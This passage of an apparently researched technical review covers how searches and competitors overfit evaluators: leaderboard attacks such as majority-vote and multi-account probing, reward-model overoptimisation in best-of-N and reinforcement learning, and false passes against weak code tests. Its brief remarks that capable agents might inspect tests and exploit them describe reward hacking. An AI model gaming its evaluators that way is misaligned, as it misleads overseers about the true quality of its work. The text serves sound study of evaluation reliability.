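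Hardt's later version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to the comparison with the previous best and to the published score. This reduces the error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. Hardt also proves that no leaderboard can beat n^(−1/3) if the scores it publishes stay close to the raw ones, so the improvement requires the noise. In his simulations, noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. Noise of that size cuts the attack's gain to about a third, so a participant could recover the loss with about ten times as many submissions.

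The Ladder's main weakness is that it tracks each account separately. Zheng shows that with M accounts the error bound becomes (M log k / n)^(1/3), and that the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard against someone who opens a new account for every submission. Publishing ranks without scores doesn't solve this either. If the ranks are exact, a participant with two accounts can change one guess at a time and see from the ranks whether each change was right. Zheng also estimates that limiting the error to one point requires about a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and asks whether most organisers wouldn't do better to release that much data for training.

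The Ladder can fail on small samples even with one account. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated data for 120 patients, split about equally between training, leaderboard and final test, with 1,000 candidate predictors unrelated to the outcome. The simulated participant tried each predictor in turn, kept the one that had caused the last rise in the published score, and then tried adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds and almost 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard showed a mean squared error of about 0.4. The expected error on fresh data was close to 1, the same as always guessing the average.

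This procedure is more worrying than the majority vote because adding one predictor at a time is a normal way to build a model. A search that keeps every small change that raises its score could overfit in much the same way without anyone intending it. As a remedy, Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose publishing the average score over random resamples of the leaderboard data, which makes it harder to tell which predictor raised the score.

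### Overfitting in real competitions

These are worst cases, and it is unclear how often anything like them happens. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* described Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to significant overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) checked this on 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of such overfitting.

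Kaggle normally divides a competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores only after it ends. If participants overfit the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy as the score, the average difference was within two points of zero, and it was negative about as often as it was positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but all five had other problems. One did not split its data randomly, one took its roughly 4,000 examples from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples.

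Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth of submissions by public score in each competition, because an average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the few best ones, which are the ones a search would return. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were about one point better than its private scores. A speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. Its best submissions tended to do slightly better on the private examples than on the public ones, although one person with that many submissions could have used the majority vote to get more than 98% of the public labels right if the labels had been yes or no.

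The differences were often larger than chance would explain, especially in the top tenth, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. However, the statistical test assumed that each submission had its own random split, which isn't realistic when many participants submit similar models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but they would want broader evidence before making this a firm rule.

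Other popular test sets have also remained reliable despite repeated use. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. When others collected new test images by the same procedure, accuracy fell by 11–14%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, attribute most of this fall to differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting.

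Fregonara and colleagues also trained 36,000 models to measure what happens when researchers choose a model's settings directly on the test set. In each of 30 runs per model type, they drew 30 random combinations of settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, the two choices had the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same combination. In 20 of 24 pairs of model type and benchmark, the average gain from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Choosing on the test set barely changed how the models ranked.

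The paper concludes from 30 randomly drawn combinations that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it and reports it. No score influenced which combination was tried next, so the experiment measures selection among fixed candidates, where theory already predicts that exploitation grows slowly. It can't show that a search with feedback would be equally harmless.

### Why real participants overfit so little

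*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that how people use a test set matters, as well as how often they use it. Blum and Hardt suggest that many participants only check whether a new submission scores well above their previous best. If they ignore all other feedback, they are in effect applying the Ladder algorithm to their own submissions.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, which is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 18% of examples. On a test of 10,000 examples, chance then typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.4 percentage points. If exactly one is right on only 2% of examples, the shift is about 0.14 points, so selecting the higher score captures much less luck. Testing a thousand similar models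 also amounts to far fewer than a thousand distinct attempts.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many possible labels for each example, as in ImageNet, also makes overfitting harder. Roelofs and colleagues think that in most of these competitions, making real progress was easier than overfitting substantially.

Most of these explanations depend on the participants' habits, so they may not carry over to an automated search. A program that makes thousands of edits and keeps any that raise the score, however slightly, isn't following the Ladder's rule. Its candidates may be less alike than models built from the same few software libraries, and many programming tests have only two outcomes, pass or fail. The search may also have better information than scores, such as the exposed answers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

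### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A competitor can also profit from luck without learning anything from its scores. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare anonymous answers from two language models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4.

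To see how much luck this could involve, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Because the models were identical, the 17-point gap can only be chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models tested with the same precision would score about 20 points too high on average.

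Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of private testing, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They did not have the final scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure what Meta gained. They acknowledge that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

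Companies that test models privately collect users' prompts as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Such data can help a company fit its models to the leaderboard's users much faster than a single score per version could.

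### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out evaluation has the same problem once its results guide later searches. If a team runs 20 searches planned in advance and publishes the program with the best held-out score, the selection error is small, as for any 20 fixed queries. But if the team redesigns its search after each held-out result, the searches become adaptive queries to the held-out set, even though no individual search has access to it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and turning each one into a validation set after one round of use. The theory supports this, because fresh examples restore the conditions for the fixed-query bound. With a fixed supply of data, however, more rounds leave fewer examples for each.

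### Errors that more examples do not remove

All the bounds above compare a score on n examples with the average score that the *same evaluator* would give on an unlimited number of examples from the same source. One can write the proxy-true gap as

(proxy score − average proxy score on unlimited examples) + (average proxy score on unlimited examples − true score).

Only the first bracket shrinks as n grows. Suppose the scoring program has a bug that counts a crash as a correct answer. A submission that always crashes scores 100% whether there are ten examples or ten million, so the first bracket is zero and the whole gap is in the second. The Ladder would publish the score as a clear improvement, and a private leaderboard that ran the same scoring program would show the same score. For the same reason, the close match between public and private scores on Kaggle is no evidence that the scoring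 code was free of bugs.

The bounds also hold only if the examples are drawn at random from the cases people care about. Hand-written test suites usually aren't built this way, and a large suite may leave out a whole type of input. Adding tests of the types it already contains would not reveal a program that fails on the missing type.

A single attempt that happens to trigger a bug in the scoring code is also enough to find it, as in the discovery formula for independent draws. The search doesn't need to accumulate small pieces of information over many queries. An adaptive search may need far fewer attempts than the formula implies if partial successes raise the score and lead it towards the bug.

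## Experiments with reward models and a known true reward

In theory, selecting on a flawed score can make outputs better at first and worse later, but the theory doesn't give the budget at which a real evaluator's selections start getting worse. Finding that budget requires true scores for many outputs. Human judgments on that scale are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges. Their 2022 paper introduced the method, and later experiments have reused its design with newer models.

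### A model in place of human judges

The true score in this design comes from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that OpenAI had earlier built to predict human preferences. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimisation proceeded. They did not use the gold scores to select answers.

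They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the original model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the original model's average.

A single pool of S outputs per prompt is enough to estimate the true score of best-of-N for any N up to S. If the outputs are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score and N of them are drawn at random, the output in position i has the highest proxy score in the draw when it is drawn and the other N − 1 all come from below it. This happens with probability C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the average of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities. It is least reliable when N is close to S, because it then depends on one or two outputs per prompt.

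### The rise and the fall

As N grew, the average gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well if they measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation offsets that rise. Their values depend on both the method and the proxy. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

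The best-of-N formula was chosen using data only up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when the experiment was extended to N = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. No satisfactory formula was found for the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for good predictions.

For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about 1,400 draws. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws.

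The next table shows how much the result depends on β. It gives the gain in true score when α = 1.

| Draws | β = 0.15 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.66 | 1.02 | 0.38 |
| Draws at the peak | about 180,000 | about 1,400 | about 150 |

Changing β by a quarter moves the peak by a factor of ten or more, because the number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence. But in this formula, stopping well before or after the peak loses little of the gain. With β = 0.2, both 100 draws and 40,000 draws give about 94% of the best possible gain. The second search uses 400 times as many draws, and judging by its proxy score, the extra draws would seem to have helped.

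In reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, and they looked much more similar than at equal divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and true reward but reached a higher peak in true reward.

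The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a budget that is best on average may be a poor choice for a particular prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 draws was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 draws, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The same answer was still top at 1,000 draws. At 30,000 draws, the top answer described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.95 for the pothole.

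*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the same general pattern of a rise and fall with methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. For best-of-N, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked well enough for every proxy, and β fell as the proxy grew. This regularity let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes.

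More training data also helped, but the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

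The size of the model that wrote the answers had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to overoptimise faster. They tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger models don't exploit an evaluator more.

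Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence either, but it did raise the proxy score. Training followed about the same gold-score curve and settled at an earlier point on it, much as if it had been stopped early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent normal noise alone wouldn't lower the gold score. On Gao and colleagues' view, selection error mostly lowers α and unfamiliar answers account for most of β, but they didn't test this division directly.

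If unfamiliar answers are the problem, collecting new comparisons during optimisation should help. If developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived this from their fitted curve but did not test it. The prediction can't hold for very large k, because each stage would then be too short for the fit to apply.

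### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple law for the effect of data, and Aouad and colleagues tried to find one in 2026. Their bound, given earlier, caps the gain in true reward at the smaller of two limits, one set by the divergence budget K and the other by the number of comparisons M.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the first, take a policy that chooses without any information about rewards. If R is the true reward of its choice minus the average, and R is normal with standard deviation σ, then e^(tR) has an average of at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A general inequality says that moving a distribution by K nats can raise the average of a quantity to at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of its exponential. Applied to tR, this gives

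gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The bound holds for every t, so one may choose the t that makes it smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the highest reward among the compared responses. If a fraction f of all responses is relevant to the prompt, applying the same calculation to the highest reward among the relevant ones gives the same expression with ln(1 + 2fM) in place of K. This limit also holds when the labels are noisy, because noisy comparisons provide no more information than exact ones.

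Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can achieve a gain of the same order as the upper bound when f√(2M) is at least 4. The designer chooses about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once to get a complete ranking, and selects from that ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the ranking would cover about 775 responses.

Their experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The training data had 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to LMArena. For testing, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

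For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a line in ln M explained 99.0%. Over this range of M, the two functions are so nearly linear in each other that ten trained proxies could hardly separate them. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so the peak clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data. The statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies when labels were noiseless. With random errors that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

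The fit implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the peak about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. However, Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts might raise the peak less than the fit implies.

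They advise letting the divergence budget K grow with ln M, which for best-of-N means increasing the number of draws in proportion to the number of comparisons. They argue that slower growth leaves possible improvements unused and that faster growth risks overoptimisation. The bound supports the first claim better than the second. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so optimising against it never lowers the expected true score. Trained proxies do cause a decline, because they give confident scores to answers about which they have little information. The researchers fit the height of the peak against M but report no fit for the divergence at which the peak occurs, which is what the advice concerns. They also tested reinforcement learning only in an idealised form, by reweighting answers the original model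 had already written, and left actual training for future work.

### How many times the curve can turn

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that in best-of-N, the expected true score changes direction at most once as N grows, for any bounded true reward. A score that has risen and then fallen will therefore not rise again at a larger budget. They describe each output by its proxy percentile u, a number between 0 and 1, and consider how true reward varies with u. The result follows because a larger N always moves weight towards outputs with higher u.

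That leaves four possible shapes: the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking". To tell which shape applies, they look at the two ends of the proxy ranking. If true reward rises with proxy score at the very top, larger budgets eventually help, and if it falls there, larger budgets eventually hurt.

The slope at the bottom is less useful, because it describes a best-of-N search with N close to zero. In a real search, going from one draw to two changes the expected true score by twice the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile. If true reward peaks at the 10th percentile and declines from there, even the second draw lowers the expected true score, although the slopes at the two ends would suggest a rise followed by a fall.

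The paper illustrates the rise and fall with a true reward proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy. With that maximum scaled to 1, the expected true reward is 0.19 for a single draw, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws, and falls to 0.27 at 100 draws and 0.03 at 1,000. Drawing too many samples loses much more reward here than in the example with β = 0.2, because the true reward drops to zero at the top of the proxy's range.

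However, the claim that the curve turns at most once is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top one in 10,000, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then averages a true reward of 0.60 with 3 draws, 0.01 with 50, and 0.63 with 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. The curve can then cross any given level at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down.

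This exception could matter in practice because a search that stops at the first decline may miss a later improvement, though a recovery may not last. The true score also rose, fell and partly recovered in the earlier rare-bug example.

### Choosing a budget from true scores

Khalaf and colleagues turn their analysis into a method called HedgeTune. The developer collects outputs with both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the N at which the expected true score stops rising. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, this N solves

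∫ r(u) × (1 + N × ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The solution could also be a minimum or one of several turning points, so it is safer to estimate the whole curve with Gao and colleagues' pool method and choose its highest point. Both approaches need the same data.

The method can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A λ of zero ignores the proxy score, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Raising λ helps as long as true reward and proxy percentile are, on average, positively correlated among the drawn outputs, with each output weighted by its chance of being picked. The guarantee of at most one peak doesn't extend to soft best-of-N, and Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning it can be numerically unstable.

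HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them for a one-time calibration from a stronger reward model or a language model judge that would be too expensive to run on every output. Even a one-time calibration may need many labels. Locating a peak near 1,400 draws requires true scores for outputs in roughly the top thousandth of the proxy ranking, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about one of these. It therefore makes sense to label mostly the outputs that the proxy scores highest, and to weight them to correct for the oversampling.

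In one of their experiments, a language model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relation between the two. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N at about 50 draws or more. This is a favourable test, because the researchers designed the flaw and knew the true reward of every output.

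A second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on the preferences of a gold reward model. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true score rose and then fell, calibration found the peak. With some proxies, selection lowered the true score from the start, and the best setting was to ignore the proxy. A developer looking only at proxy scores would have seen steady improvement in both cases.

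### Pessimistic selection

One can change how the search chooses among draws instead of limiting their number. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect evaluator. They measure the evaluator's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true scores on the model's ordinary outputs.

The answer depends on coverage, which is how likely the original model already is to produce the desired outputs. For a target policy, the coverage coefficient C is the ratio of each output's probability under the target to its probability under the original model, averaged over the target's outputs. A high C means poor coverage. If one in a thousand of the original model's outputs is good, and the target policy produces only the good ones in their original proportions, C is 1,000.

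For any selection rule, there are provably cases where the result falls short of the target by at least ¼ × √C × ε. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator therefore needs to be more accurate when good outputs are rare, because an error confined to rare outputs hardly affects ε.

For best-of-N, the bound on the shortfall has two parts. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they are

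C/N + √N × ε.

The first part shrinks as the search becomes more likely to draw a good output. The second grows because best-of-N can make any output up to N times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by up to N. Suppose an evaluator scores every output correctly except one in 10,000, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Its ε is only 0.01, but the second part is 0.1 at 100 draws and 1 at 10,000 draws, when most searches have drawn a misjudged output.

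Even with the best N, which balances the two parts, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule achieves ε. Huang and colleagues attribute this to N determining both how many good outputs the search finds and how strongly it optimizes against the evaluator.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these roles. It gives each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ, where β is now a setting that controls caution. It works as follows:

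1. Draw N outputs and find the threshold λ at which their weights average 1.
2. Draw up to N new outputs one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted output, or one further random draw if none is accepted.

More draws bring the result closer to a fixed target distribution and don't push it further towards extreme scores. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, then λ is about 0.55, and no output becomes more than about 4.5 times as likely as it was originally, however large N gets. An exploit that turns up once in 1,000 draws would be the final output at most 0.45% of the time. Best-of-N with 10,000 draws would almost always return it if it had the highest score.

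The same cap applies to outputs that don't exploit the evaluator. If a correct solution appears once in 1,000 draws, this search will return it at most 0.45% of the time. Pessimistic selection is therefore much better suited to tasks where fairly good outputs are common, such as answering everyday questions, than to searches for a rare discovery. A smaller β raises the cap for both discoveries and exploits. The β that gives the best guarantee depends on ε and C, so choosing it also requires some information about true scores.

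In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of pessimistic selection didn't fall. The theory guarantees only that expected performance won't drop below a certain level once N is large enough, so a search that starts above that level can still get worse.

### Applying the results to other searches

A gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole higher than the sponge, although the sponge is the usual answer. Gao and colleagues regard this mismatch between its labels and people's actual intentions as the main limitation of their work. If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, the search can exploit both, and the experiment will record the result as an improvement. The true decline may then start earlier than the measured one. Gao and colleagues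 based both on GPT-3 models, which makes shared mistakes likely. Aouad and colleagues used different model families, but these may still make similar mistakes.

The divergence at the peak also can't serve as a query budget for another kind of search. If a coding agent reads error messages between attempts, one informative message might change its next program more than a thousand independent draws would. The values of α and β are also specific to a particular evaluator and set of prompts. Researchers can still reuse the procedure of scoring the selected outputs at several budgets with a better evaluation and finding where their quality stops improving.

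The models of 2022 were probably too weak to manipulate an evaluator on purpose. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might do so, and warned that their scaling laws could then stop holding. Their curves describe a search that gradually moves into regions where the evaluator is unreliable. An agent that can inspect the tests and write a program to exploit them could make the true score collapse in a single step, with no earlier decline as a warning.

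## Experiments with pass/fail checkers

Reward models give every output a graded score, but many evaluators, such as test suites for programs and answer checkers for maths solutions, return only a pass or a fail. The usual way to search against such an evaluator is resampling, which draws up to N outputs from a model, one at a time, and returns the first that passes, or nothing if none does.

Suppose that on one task the draws are independent, and each has probability a of being a correct output that passes and probability f of being a false pass. A draw that passes is then correct with probability a/(a + f), however many draws were rejected before it. A larger budget N makes it more likely that some draw passes, but doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

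Across a mixture of tasks, however, this share falls as N grows. Suppose every task has f = 0.01, but a is 0.5 for the easy half and 0.001 for the hard half.

| Draws allowed | Tasks with a correct output | Tasks with a false pass | Tasks with no output | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 74% | 96% |
| 10 | 49% | 6% | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 52% | 31% | 17% | 62% |
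| 1,000 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |

Within ten draws, nearly every easy task has an accepted output, and 98% of those outputs are correct. After that, almost all new acceptances come from hard tasks, where ten out of eleven accepted outputs are false passes.

In this example, extra draws never reduce the number of tasks with a correct output. They mostly replace "no output" with a wrong output, which is harmful only if a wrong output is worse than none. If a correct output is worth 1 and a false pass is worth −4, each draw on a single task is worth a − 4f on average. When that value is positive, it is best to keep drawing until something passes, and when it is negative, it is best not to start. A limit in between makes sense only when the user doesn't know how hard the task is. In the example, the best limit is four draws. If all four fail, there is a 94% chance that the task is hard, and a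 fifth draw would lose more through false passes than it would gain through correct outputs.

A graded evaluator that ranks exploits above correct outputs can lead to much more exploitation than a pass/fail evaluator, even on a single task, because best-of-N then returns a correct output only if it has drawn no exploit. On an easy task, it would return a correct output in 37% of searches with 100 draws and almost never with 1,000. With a pass/fail evaluator, 98% of the accepted outputs on that task are correct at any budget.

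*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes the general case by comparing the highest scores of correct answers with the highest scores of wrong ones. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A wrong answer is as likely as a correct one to score above 2, but about 4,700 times as likely to score above 6. A large enough search will therefore select a wrong answer, even though correct answers score higher on average.

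### The accuracy ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this argument about pass/fail evaluators and tested it on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both sets come with a few tests per task, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The paper used the original tests as the evaluator and the extended ones to measure the true score. Most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

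Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the extended tests more often. The derivation suggests that this is because a weaker model has a smaller a, which lowers a/(a + f) unless f shrinks in proportion. Resampling can't change this ratio on any task, so each model's accuracy has a ceiling, which is its accuracy among passing programs averaged over tasks. Several models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of draws would let them match it.

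The ceilings are estimates, because the models never wrote a passing program for some tasks. Command Light, the weakest model, still had no passing program for a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks after 1,000 attempts at each. The difference between models came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

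Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false passes and found ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or took too long on large inputs. None of these bugs required an attempt to fool the tests, so the experiment shows that weak tests can limit a search even without deliberate exploitation.

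One experiment looked for the best limit on attempts by giving each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. It replayed each model's 200 programs per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. The best limit was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough.

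The false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts because the tasks varied sharply in difficulty. Models solved many tasks on nearly every attempt and others on almost none, much like the easy and hard tasks above. Stroebl and colleagues built a similar two-type model and fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B. In the fitted model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests reject three quarters of wrong programs. With these numbers, the best limit is three attempts if the penalty for a false pass is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2.

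The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limits for those two families were much higher, especially when the penalty for a false pass was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. False passes may start to dominate sooner when a model solves each task either at once or hardly ever. A model with many tasks of middling difficulty would keep finding correct programs for longer.

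The ceiling applies to a search that returns the first output to pass. A search could instead collect several passing programs, run them on new inputs and look for disagreements, which might expose some false passes. Stroebl and colleagues did not test strategies that continue after a program has passed.

Their specific numbers also come from models from 2024 and earlier. Current models can probably solve most of these short tasks on the first attempt, so a useful replication would need harder tasks with equally thorough hidden tests. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) extends the theory to training data that developers collect by keeping solutions that pass a check. Heavy sampling adds solutions to very hard problems that a smaller budget would have missed, and these solutions are the most likely to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also extends the theory, by first measuring a given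 evaluator's errors and then using them to decide how far to rely on it.

### Evaluators that discard correct solutions

An evaluator's mistakes can also hurt a search by removing good work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studied a search that builds maths solutions step by step. A model proposes several next steps, an evaluator scores the unfinished solutions, and the search extends the highest-scoring ones and drops the rest. The scores are graded, but each decision to keep or drop a solution works like a pass/fail check.

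The baseline was plain repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution had the right answer, so false passes of finished solutions did not affect the results. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, wrote the solutions. Of the two types of evaluator, one estimated the chance that an unfinished solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

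With one finished solution per problem, guided search did better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, it led by more than 20 percentage points when it used the step-judging evaluator. Repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, guided search with the outcome-predicting evaluator fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The comparison gave guided search an advantage, because it generated eight candidates for each unfinished solution it kept.

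Bad selection was the main cause. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the outcome-predicting evaluator, the search at some step produced a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but kept only ones that couldn't. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of steps. If a search had a 95% chance of keeping a workable solution at each step, it would still have one after ten steps only about 60% of the time. Independent sampling avoids this risk because a mistake in one sample doesn't affect the others.

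Yu and colleagues also tested unfamiliar problems by leaving one difficulty level of MATH out of training. With the outcome-predicting evaluator, the deficit at 32 solutions grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points on level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 points on level 5. This is probably because the evaluator ranks unfinished solutions less accurately when they differ from its training data. Correct solutions are also rarer on hard problems, so the search has fewer chances to keep one. With the step-judging evaluator, the deficits on levels 4 and 5 were already 43.8 and 37.8 points, and they grew by only 2.3 and 1.3 points.

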